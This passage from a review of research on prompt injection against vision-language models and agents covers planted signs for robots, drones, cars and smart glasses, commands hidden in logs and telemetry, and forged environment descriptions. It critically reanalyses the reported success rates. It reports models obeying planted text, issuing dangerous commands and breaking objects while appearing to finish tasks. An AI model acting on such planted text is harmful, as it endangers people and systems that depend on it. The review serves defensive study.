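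success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials, or about 632 of 1,800, and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, or about 485. Gemini mentioned the note more often, in 52.1% of trials, but obeyed it in only 56.4% of those. The attack therefore succeeded at similar rates against the two models. Qwen mentioned the note in only 24.2% of trials and obeyed it in only 20.7% of those.

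The researchers interpret the first number as attention to text in the scene and the second as willingness to defer to it. The second interpretation is reasonable, but the first goes too far, because a model can notice a note without mentioning it. The reply had to give the object and basket first and end with a brief explanation, so a model that had read the note and dismissed it had little reason to mention it. The models may therefore have noticed more notes than they mentioned. If so, they obeyed a smaller share of the notes they noticed than of those they mentioned.

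The distinction still matters for an inspection robot because, unlike a sorting robot, it can't stay safe by overlooking text. Its safety depends on how it responds to the text it reads, and GPT-4o handled such text worst of the three.

### Smart glasses and medical images

A person can also act on a misled model's advice. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied smart glasses that answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Some of its attacks could cause physical harm by sending the wearer away from an exit or hiding a hazard such as stairs. Others made the model use offensive language, describe a person unfairly, give a negative account of an event or refuse to describe a scene.

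The researchers tested 12 models on 600 digital images, 100 for each of the six attacks, and then on more than 200 photographs taken indoors with Meta smart glasses, in which the planted text was printed on paper. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each attack had succeeded. An attack on exit directions counted as a success only if the model gave a wrong answer without attributing it to the planted text. This criterion is sensible because a wearer who hears that the direction comes from a sign can at least look at the sign.

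With printed text, attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B always succeeded on the refusal, exit-direction and hazard tasks. GPT-4o gave false reassurance about hazards in 61.5% of cases but never gave the wrong exit direction. Claude Haiku's highest attack success rate on any task was 23%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60% in real settings, which doesn't match these figures. Nearly all the figures are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on only 26 photographs, so GPT-4o's 61.5% would be 16 of 26.

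These rates also come from bright pictures taken within two metres of the text, which made the attack easier. In a separate comparison, the success rate fell from 66.7% at one metre to 28.6% at two and a half metres on Qwen3-VL-235B, and from 26.2% to zero on GPT-4o. Dim light and a slanted view usually made less difference than distance.

A suspicious wearer might wonder why there was text in these photographs, but text often belongs in a medical image. A scan may carry the patient's name, a marker for left or right, a scale or a measurement, and a model that reads the scan may need all of them. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) examined prompt injection in cancer imaging, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examined it in surgery.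 A hospital could not prevent these attacks by removing all text from its images, because a missing side marker can also be dangerous. Industrial gauges present the same difficulty.

### Simulated drones, homes and robot teams

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on three systems that use vision-language models. One chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one helps a drone find a particular police car, and one drives a car. The researchers digitally added the signs to simulated drone pictures and to driving pictures from real streets. The vision-language models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The researchers designed the signs on one set of pictures and tested them on another, with over a hundred pictures in total.

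An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers also counted how often that happened with no sign in the picture. The rates on the new pictures were:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
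| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Without a sign, InternVL still made the attacker's preferred driving decision in a third of cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the signs account for almost all of the bad decisions. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 95.5% for the police-car task, but the highest rate in its results tables is 92.5%.

Burbano and colleagues call all of these attacks command hijacking, but only some of their signs contained commands. The driving signs had instructions for the car. In the police-car task, the sign was a false police marking on an ordinary car, which is false evidence.

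The group also tested the attack on a simulated drone that acted on the model's choice. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof rather than a neighbouring one covered in debris. When a sign falsely described the debris-covered roof as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is higher than the 71.4% for still pictures, although the scenes and hazards were different. The test does show that the attack can work despite changes in height, angle and light during a flight.

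Adversarial patches like the toaster sticker were much less effective on the landing task. On a third model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of cases. A patch covering 64% succeeded in 40% of cases but would be too big to hide. For this kind of system, readable words appear to be a more practical attack than a pattern designed to confuse the model's vision.

In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to make household robots plan harmful acts using requests that appear as writing in the room. They call this an indirect environmental jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to do something that its safety training should prevent. The researchers digitally added 3,957 harmful requests to pictures of 544 scenes from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and used GPT-4o to check whether each resulting plan was harmful. The attack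 succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 59% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5.

A model complied with 29% of the harmful requests when the researchers gave them directly, as a user would, and with 57% when they put the same requests into the scene without rewording them. Safety training may therefore teach models to scrutinise users' requests more than text in a camera's view, which would help explain these results. Qwen3-VL's position at the top needs more caution, because the researchers used other Qwen models to develop the attacks, which may have made the attacks more effective against that family.

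They also used planted text to stop robots from doing ordinary chores. GPT-4o's success rate at planning the chores fell from 53% to 13%, a drop of about three-quarters, although the paper gives the drop as 56.6%. DeepSeek-VL2 could hardly do the chores even without the planted text, so the small fall in its rate, from 12% to 10%, isn't evidence of resistance.

When one model controls several robots, text that reaches one of them can affect the others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen using LLaMAR, a planning system for robot teams. They ran 252 trials with GPT-4o-mini, mostly five for each condition. LLaMAR cannot read writing in a scene, so they added the planted text directly to a robot's list of observations. They describe their success rates as upper bounds because a real system would sometimes misread the text. These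 bounds apply only to the texts they tried, since a different text might work better.

The simulator recorded whether the robots carried out the attacker's actions, so the results did not depend on another model's judgement. The researchers reported the average share of those actions completed, not the share of trials that succeeded. In one test, the attacker wanted a single robot to break two objects. The robot completed 20% of the attacker's actions when a plain order appeared among its observations, compared with 50% when the same order appeared in the task description. Presenting the order as a notice about a problem in the kitchen raised the figure for observations to 70%, so the model's partial resistance to orders in observations disappeared when the order came with a plausible reason.

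Longer attacks were harder. Text in the observations achieved 15% on average for a goal of four steps that had to happen in order, compared with 63% for the two breakages. This was because only the part of LLaMAR that chooses the next action read the planted text, while the part that sets subtasks kept returning to the real task.

In teams of two, planted text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to take harmful actions in all five runs, but text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. LLaMAR puts all the robots' observations into one prompt, starting with the first robot's, and asks the model for each robot's next action. Nagaraja and colleagues think the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it processes the text in the second robot's observations. This explanation is incomplete, because the model receives the whole prompt before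 it writes anything. When the first test was repeated, the planted text affected the second robot in only three of five runs, so results from so few runs are uncertain. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the attack's spread between robots.

In 13 of the 30 team trials with planted text, the robots achieved the attacker's whole goal and also finished their assigned task. A supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong. The robot that broke things was often not the one that had received the text, so an investigator could easily blame the wrong input.

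### Printed signs in front of real vehicles

Burbano and colleagues also used a small robotic car with a camera. They put a second vehicle in its path, so the right decision was to stop, and placed a printed sign either on that vehicle or to one side. An attack succeeded if the model told the car to go. GPT-4o did this in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with the sign to the side. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

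UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the signs as overriding the car's navigation, but the percentages come from the models' decisions about photographs taken with the car's camera, not from counting collisions. The researchers removed the whole sign for the control photographs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a harmless sign would have had any effect. The greeting on the sorting table was a better control in that respect.

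In one of these tests, GPT-4o's explanation correctly identified the vehicle ahead and warned that moving forward could cause a collision. GPT-4o then took the sign as an indication that moving was safe and told the car to proceed, although it had the information it needed to reject the sign.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the name the operator has given the model but not what the user has asked. They first tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors, with over 100 requests involving questions about the scene, task planning and navigation. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained a word chosen by the attacker.

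In simulation, most attack success rates were above 70%, and many were as high as 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%. The task could matter as much as the model. In the simulated city, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 20% of the time for questions and 95% for navigation.

The team then put planted text in the path of a real ground vehicle, which sent its camera images to a server and received movement commands back. For navigation indoors and on an outdoor road, success rates on six models ranged from 80% to 98%. These figures need care because the success criterion is loose. A reply that quoted the sign in order to reject it would count as a success. So would a legitimate reply that happened to contain the chosen word, such as "stop", which is among the vehicle's normal commands. The results tables don't include rates without the planted text, which would show how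 often this happened.

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewing angle, but their own measurements disagree:

| Model | 1 metre away | 5 metres away | Head-on | 60° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 36% | 93% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 21% | 97% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 28% | 98% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 31% | 99% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 17% | 95% | 18% |
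| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 5% | 67% | 3% |

Darkness had less effect, with rates of 55% to 97% at night. Volunteers rated the text's legibility three out of five at 60°, so people could still read some of the text that the models missed.

The drop in the attack's success rate with distance protects a moving vehicle less than the table suggests. As the researchers point out, a vehicle gets a clearer view of a sign as it drives towards it. The attack may also need to succeed only once, like the false traffic signs discussed earlier. This doesn't apply to a fixed camera if the nearest place an outsider can reach is five metres away.

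### Why the rates cannot be compared

Five of these studies tested GPT-4o, so their results for that model show how much depends on the experiment:

| Study | GPT-4o's task | What counted as success | Rate without the attack | Rate with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Choose an object and a basket | The choice matched the attacker's aim | 0% with a greeting | 27.0% |
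| Li and colleagues, smart glasses | Answer a wearer's question | GPT-5.2 judged that the attack had worked | Not given | 0% to 61.5% |
| Li and colleagues, simulated homes | Plan a household robot's actions | GPT-4o judged the plan harmful | Not given | 59% |
| Burbano and colleagues, robotic car | Stop or go | The model chose to go | 4.3% | 87.8% or 92.5% |
| Ling and colleagues, ground vehicle | Choose the next movement | The attacker's word appeared in the reply | Not given | 95% |

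The vehicle and sorting-robot results can't be compared directly, so they don't show that real vehicles are easier to attack. The sorting study averaged over all twenty notes, including those that never worked, while both vehicle studies searched for effective text before the final test. It would be fairer to compare the vehicle results with those for the sorting study's best note. The decisions also differed in difficulty, because the car had few commands to choose from and the attacker needed one of them, whereas some notes on the sorting table had to change both the object and the basket.

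The ranking of models also varies between studies. A version of Qwen3-VL was the most resistant model on the sorting table and the most vulnerable in the simulated homes, and another version was the most vulnerable overall in the smart-glasses tests. The studies used different model sizes, tasks and planted texts. A buyer who chose a model because it resisted attacks in one study could end up with the most vulnerable model for a different job.

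Most of these experiments also reduce a robot's work to one decision about one picture. A moving robot sees a sign from many positions, and each new view is another chance to make or detect a mistake. A sign designed for a single known view can fail in others. In the drone-landing test, signs designed for particular pictures succeeded in 84.4% of those pictures but only 48.4% of new ones.

Testing a model on a still picture also doesn't show what its output would cause. On a real sorting line, the arm might fail to pick up the object, a controller might reject the command, or a worker might remove the note. Any of these would make the true risk lower than the measured rate. Nagaraja and colleagues found that almost every harmful action the model attempted went ahead, but their simulated kitchen had none of the safety interlocks of an industrial plant.

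An attack can also do more harm than a single wrong answer suggests. In one of the kitchen tasks, the robot had to put away a mug that the attacker wanted broken. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away. In some of these runs it then put away everything else, but it could no longer finish the task. A test that recorded only the robot's next decision would miss this permanent damage.

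### How old the tested models are

A company installing a robot now would probably choose a newer model than those tested in the experiments above. GPT-4o, released in 2024, still appears in studies published in 2026. Most of the models Ling and colleagues used are also from 2024, and the newest in any of the experiments were about a year old by December 2026. Researchers have good reasons to use older models, since experiments take time and a familiar model allows comparisons with earlier work.

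Newer models could be either more or less vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates on new pictures to its better reading of text, and Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted attacks well because it read text poorly. If they are right, better vision will make models vulnerable to more attacks unless developers also train them to give planted text less weight.

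The smart-glasses study allows one direct comparison between model generations. Even with the small number of photographs taken into account, Gemini 3 Flash wasn't safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every respect. False reassurance about hazards fell from 88% of cases to none, and the success rate of the attack that made models refuse to describe a scene fell from 100% to 4%. But wrong exit directions rose from 23% to 54%, and unfair descriptions of people rose from 77% to 92%.

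No published study seems to have repeated the robot experiments on models from late 2026. The closest evidence is from *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (September 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. The models had to decide whether an image was real or made by AI, and misleading text in the image made them substantially less reliable. The paper counted only images that a model had classified correctly without the text, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the attack's success rate. Text in an image can therefore still mislead newer models, but judging whether an image is real is a different task from controlling a robot.

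## Experiments with logs, tickets and screen text

Agents also read text about equipment in the records that software and staff keep. Most published experiments on this route tested agents that diagnose faults from logs or operate a computer through its screen, using cloud services, websites and office programs. The main exception is a study of driverless mining trucks.

### How an outsider's text gets into a log

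Software often records the input that caused an error, so outsiders can add text to a log that they can't open. For example, a web server usually logs the requested address when a page is missing, and a login system usually logs the user name from a failed attempt. An agent that later investigates the errors reads the record as a description of the fault, although an outsider wrote part of it.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, an article from the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates injection through logs from a web server, a remote-login service and Windows. In each case, planted text made a language model give a false source for the request when it summarised the log. In the Windows example, the false source was another computer in the same organisation, so an analyst could have investigated the wrong machine. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates, so it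 shows only that the attack can work. Documented length limits may not keep instructions out of a log. One field had a documented limit of 20 characters, but the log recorded all 120 that the author entered.

### Copying a command and being influenced by it

*LogJack*, a benchmark by the independent researcher Harsh Shah, measures how often such attacks work. It has 42 payloads modelled on log entries, error reports and similar records from Amazon's cloud services. Thirty-two contain a harmful command, and ten are harmless controls. Some of the attacks are blatant, some look like routine repair advice, and others split the command up or hide it in structured data.

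In April 2026 Shah tested eight models with three prompts. The "active" prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" one told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the "encouraged" one told it to carry out any fix it identified. Shah ran each payload five times with each combination of model and prompt, for a total of 160 attack trials per combination. The test software intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect.

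Shah counted a hijack when the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. A broader measure, influence, counted any dangerous command, including one that the model had composed itself. The active prompt gave these results:

| Model | Copied the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Recognised the attack | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
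| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It issued none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably had some influence. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret because it copied the planted command in 14 trials, but its overall rate of dangerous commands was no higher on the attack logs than on the harmless ones.

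The hijack rates may be too low, because Shah ended each trial at the first dangerous command. A model that started with a command of its own might have gone on to run the planted one. Repeated trials also make the results look more precise than they are, as in the sorting-table study. *LogJack* gives 2.3% as the upper limit for Sonnet's true hijack rate, but treating the payloads as 32 separate tests would raise that limit to about 11%.

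The passive prompt reduced copying to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still copied the command in 30% of trials. With the active prompt, six of the eight models ran at least one planted command that would have exposed the system's credentials or let an attacker's code control it. Neither Claude model did this with any prompt.

Disguising the attack made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attack in all five trials, but in all five trials of a disguised one, it ran a command that the log presented as part of a fictitious company procedure. Devstral ran the same kind of command, explaining that the logs documented the solution.

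Shah also argues that recognising an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, because both Claude models recognised most attacks and still issued some dangerous commands. The totals don't prove this. Sonnet recognised the attack in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, so the two may never have happened in the same trial. The same is true of Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides a clearer example. It identified a command as suspicious and removed the outside address that would have received stolen data, but still ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

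Models also issued dangerous commands without an attacker's involvement. On the harmless control logs, Llama did so in 22 of 50 trials and Opus in nine. Some of these logs were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, which Shah included to see whether models would repeat the finished repairs. In a plant, the equivalent mistake would be to read that a technician bypassed a valve last month and bypass it again. The counts are approximate because Shah identified dangerous commands using fixed text patterns without validating them.

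### False explanations that lead to harmful repairs

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security, 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested a more elaborate attack on agents that manage IT systems. The attacker can use only the system's public website and knows nothing about the agent behind it.

The attacker sends faulty requests, which fill the system's telemetry with errors and planted text. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent. While investigating, the agent finds the planted text, which gives a false cause for the errors and recommends a matching repair. The application has no fault, since the attacker's requests caused the errors.

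The researchers used three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service), two types of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to propose one of three repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, returning a program to an old version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's aim, so the results measure bad proposals rather than actual damage. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked.

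The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Returning to an old version worked most often, in 93% of trials, compared with 88% for each of the other repairs. Pasquini and colleagues suggest this is because it looks the most like ordinary maintenance, but the difference is only about three trials in 60.

In one demonstration, the agent read several measurements before it reached the poisoned log. It then adopted the false cause and added the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied and the agent had looked up itself. An engineer who checked the version before approving the repair would have found it correct, and might have trusted the rest of the diagnosis more.

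The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections in the set-up that was easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the trials. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of false explanations, because several of the standard injections were role-play requests written for chatbots. A command written like a log entry would have been a fairer test, and *LogJack* found that such commands often work on GPT-4o. The successful text also combined false evidence with a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the false cause would have been enough alone.

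In the shop, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials with only about five or six poisoned records for every hundred requests. In the hotel service, it succeeded in 82%, even though the service recorded only web addresses from the attacker and the standard encoding garbled the text planted in them.

The attack also worked without an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 trials when a GPT-4.1 agent checked the three applications as it would on a regular schedule. Agents that make routine inspections could be vulnerable too, unless something removes the planted text first. The researchers' own sanitiser did this when they repeated the main attacks.

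### Tickets and runbooks with honest mistakes

A support ticket describes a problem that someone wants fixed, and a runbook lists the steps for diagnosing and fixing a known problem. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) classify tickets as untrusted in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents for networks and IT systems. They consider internal runbooks only partly trustworthy, because runbooks can be outdated or tampered with. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents that run cloud software, likewise covers harm from an agent's own errors as well as from attackers.

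The truck study shows how an honest mistake in a ticket can mislead an agent. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) examined 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Staff often write these tickets in the field after a truck has stopped, so the reported time can be several minutes late, and some tickets include a theory about the cause. Using Claude Sonnet 5 throughout, the researchers compared a single agent that read the whole ticket with several agents that investigated separately, only one of which saw the reporter's theory.

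In one incident, a truck stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and the search had switched off when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit. The reporter had noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory and missed the fault. In the other set-up, an agent that had information about the excess speed but not the theory found the fault, although its explanation ranked only third.

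Hiding the theory from every agent would have caused a different failure. In another incident, only the agent that received the reporter's theory produced the correct explanation, and both expert reviewers gave that explanation full marks. A wrong theory also doesn't always mislead an agent, since in a third incident the single agent read one and still found the faulty part of the code.

Seegers and colleagues didn't rerun the single agent with the theory removed from the ticket, so they can't be certain that the theory caused its mistake at the ramp. The group of agents found the faulty file in 10 of 12 cases and the single agent in eight, a gap they accept could be due to chance. But they cite an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnoses, in which Riddell and colleagues found that agents rarely abandoned an early theory or a hint from the prompt, even when later evidence contradicted it. An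 attacker could exploit this tendency by putting a plausible theory in a ticket, though nobody did so in the truck study.

Agents that rely on runbooks have trouble when the runbooks don't cover the problem. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed an agent at Amazon Web Services through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. When an internal software library caused a new kind of failure, the agent retrieved a loosely related runbook that was little help. On another occasion, it generalised from another service's runbook and proposed a new step to check a log file that didn't exist in that system. A human reviewer rejected the change.

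*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) warns that a once-correct runbook may become unsafe after the system changes, and that an agent may retrieve an old, incorrect diagnosis as support for a new one. If so, an attacker who got one false diagnosis into the records could mislead several later investigations. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for large computer systems, offers a sensible rule: past incidents can suggest what to check, but the agent must confirm each suggestion with current evidence.

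### Text on a computer screen

A computer-use agent operates a program as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Earlier papers reported attack success rates of 42% to 98% against such agents, mostly on older models or on the most vulnerable model in each test. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) recreated the published techniques by hand and tried them on newer models. The tests used multi-step tasks on eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal.

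None of 140 valid multi-step attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which puts the true success rate for these attacks below about 2.6%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its own instructions were to follow any notices on the page. An automated attacker that revised its text up to five times per attack also failed in all 100 trials. Saban attributes the earlier high rates largely to computer-optimised wording, but these trials can't confirm that because the automated attacker never succeeded. Better training probably explains part of the change, since the success rate of browser attacks in Anthropic's own tests fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6.

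The same two models were much more vulnerable as coding agents. Attacks hidden in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular task, had average success rates of 33.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that the models' resistance is specific to web browsing, where developers have concentrated their safety training. Following a skill file is also part of an agent's job, while obeying a notice on a web page usually isn't. A maintenance procedure is more like a skill file, so the browser results may understate the risk to agents that use one.

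Where the text appears on the screen may also matter. Saban repeated part of *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of visible attacks on computer-use agents. The newer models attempted a harmful action in one of 30 trials when the text was in a pop-up, and in five of 20 when it was part of the page's normal content. Login pages stopped most of those five attempts from going further. The second result is more relevant here because an alarm description on an operator interface is normal content, but it comes from only 20 trials.

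Other recent tests found weaknesses but measured less. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed text in screenshots of ten phone apps, and all five agents it tested were vulnerable. How realistic the text looked did not predict whether an attack would succeed. The test covered only one action per screenshot and did not include a comparison without an attack, so some of the wrong actions may have been ordinary mistakes. In *AgentHijack* (2026), many altered images changed the model's output, but far fewer led to a command that the computer carried out.

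*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent treats planted data as if it came from a trusted source. The researchers used these attacks to make web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on the wrong thing. On an operator interface, a false label could similarly lead an agent to stop the wrong pump.

No public injection test appears to have used an industrial operator interface. Lin and colleagues built the closest system, a data-centre agent, and their published tests cover its competence and its handling of risky clicks. They note that industrial software often has custom icons whose purpose even human operators can't work out by sight. An agent might rely more on written labels there, which would make a false label more dangerous, but nobody has tested this.

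### From cloud logs to equipment logs

Direct evidence is scarce even for IT systems. Bilal and colleagues single out the telemetry attack by Pasquini's group as a direct test, but say much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents. Applying these results to industrial plants therefore involves some guesswork.

The use of free text should carry over, since work orders, shift notes and plant software's error messages all have room for a false explanation and a recommended repair. An agent's trust in records should carry over too, because a maintenance agent that ignored the maintenance history would be of little use. The truck incidents, which involved real machinery and ordinary tickets, support this.

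Fixed formats, such as numeric tags, remain an obstacle to injected text. But a format that only makes text awkward may not help much, as the garbled web addresses showed. A plant's engineers would need to test what each field accepts instead of trusting its documentation.

Outsiders would also find it harder to set up such an attack on a machine. A public website accepts requests from anyone, but a machine controller normally doesn't, so they would have to start with something like a customer's fault report. In the cloud experiments, the attacker's requests also caused the errors that the planted text explained. A machine's vibration readings wouldn't support a false note about a worn bearing unless the attacker could alter them too.

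An agent with a narrow set of commands can do less damage. Shah's test agents could issue any command, and *LogJack* describes its results as an upper bound for agents with more limited tools. An agent that can only draft work orders and adjust a few settings can't install an attacker's program. But Pasquini's group succeeded with repairs that resembled normal maintenance. Even a short list of permitted actions may also include some that are harmful at the wrong moment, such as stopping a cooling pump.

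Work on equipment is also usually slower. The Amazon agent posted its first comment on a ticket after a median of 36 seconds, whereas a work order may wait days for a technician, who can look at the machine before starting. The delay gives people time to notice a false diagnosis, but also to copy it into handover notes and other records. If nobody notices, the damage may be harder to undo, because a plant can't restore a ruined bearing from a backup.

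## Simulated robots and control rooms given false state or forged messages

Most researchers who tested signs and logs measured a model's answer but not its consequences. In two studies from 2026, a simulator carried out the models' decisions and researchers checked the effects. In one, robots acted on a false description of their surroundings, and in the other, a team of model-run operators received forged messages while running a simulated nuclear plant.

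### A false description of the room

Some robot planners never see the room they work in. Other software converts camera images, maps and the results of earlier actions into a written description, known as the environment state, and a language model plans from that. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, made parts of this description false to see what the robots would do. They call the attack Environment State-Text Injection. (The microgrid study was by a different Liu.)

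The attacker could falsify five kinds of entry: an object's properties, its position relative to other things, what the robot can do with it, which stage the task has reached, and whether the last action worked. A false position might send the robot to the wrong shelf, and a false report of failure might start an unnecessary recovery. The experiment's rules let the attacker change only existing entries relevant to the attack, and did not allow inventing objects or adding a separate order.

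The user's request, the model, and the software that carried out the plan also stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a change of plan to the description and not to a different task. The unchanged request also makes the attack hard to spot. In one example, the user asked for bread and the robot picked up a tomato. A filter that examined only the user's request would have found nothing wrong.

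Most of these entries are false evidence, like the wrong pressure reading at the pump. A false rule about the stage of a task is borderline between evidence and instruction, since it specifies what has to happen next. Liu and colleagues don't report success rates for each kind of entry, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from these rules.

### Plans and outcomes counted separately

The researchers used three simulated set-ups. In *ProgPrompt* (2022), a language model writes a household task as a short program, and an interpreter runs the actions one by one. VoxPoser plans a robot arm's movements with three-dimensional maps that score each position. The third set-up was AI2-THOR, the household simulator from the jailbreak experiments.

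Each task ran without any added text, with harmless added text and with the attack. An attack succeeded at planning if the robot's plan adopted the attacker's goal, and at execution if the simulator showed at the end that the goal had come about. Liu and colleagues calculated both rates over the same tests, those in which the agent completed the user's task when nobody attacked it:

planning rate = tests in which the plan adopted the attacker's goal ÷ tests completed without an attack

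execution rate = tests in which the goal came about ÷ tests completed without an attack

This keeps an agent's ordinary incompetence from looking like resistance. The results were:

| Set-up | Model | User's task completed without an attack | Planning rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.3% | 100% | 47.1% |
| ProgPrompt | GPT-5.6-luna | 36.7% | 98.2% | 63.6% |
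| ProgPrompt | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 30.0% | 91.1% | 44.4% |
| VoxPoser | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.3% | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| VoxPoser | GPT-5.6-luna | 38.7% | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| VoxPoser | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 41.3% | 100% | 48.4% |
| AI2-THOR | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-5.6-luna | 70.0% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| AI2-THOR | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 68.7% | 100% | 50.5% |

With one exception, the models planned what the attacker wanted more than 90% of the time. The attacker then achieved the goal in a third to two-thirds of tests. Some of these rates come from few tests. If each set-up had 150 tests in total, which fits the percentages, DeepSeek's 42.1% on VoxPoser is 16 of 38.

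The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 89.32% at planning and 43.69% at execution. These are percentage-point leads over the best of five rival attacks, and both come from tests of Qwen in AI2-THOR, where the rivals hardly worked. The lead at execution was much smaller on VoxPoser, where the attack scored 42.1% with DeepSeek and the best rival scored 39.5%, probably a difference of one test.

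One rival attack put a plain command into the same description. Against GPT-5.6-luna in AI2-THOR, the command achieved the attacker's goal in 6.7% of tests, compared with 34.3% for false entries, as would be expected if the model had learned to reject commands in its data but still rely on the data itself. DeepSeek, by contrast, adopted the command's goal in 88.5% of its AI2-THOR tests. The comparison favours the false entries, because the researchers made sure these fitted the scene and agreed with one another but took no such care over the commands.

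When the entries no longer had to agree with each other, DeepSeek's planning rate in AI2-THOR fell from 100% to 37.5%. This is encouraging for defenders, since an attacker who controls only one of several data sources would struggle to keep the whole description consistent.

The harmless text helps rule out distraction as an explanation. It barely changed how often DeepSeek completed the user's tasks in ProgPrompt and AI2-THOR, and Qwen's completion rate on ProgPrompt rose from 30.0% to 50.7%. Liu and colleagues don't explain that rise, but perhaps the extra text made the scene easier to understand.

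### Why many bad plans fail

A robot can't put a mug in a microwave unless it is holding the mug and the door is open. Roboticists call such requirements preconditions, and a simulator rejects an action that doesn't meet them. A plan can also fail if it includes a movement the robot can't make, or if an object is missing or out of reach. The attacker needs the whole sequence to work, so the attack can fail if the plan leaves out a single step, such as opening the door.

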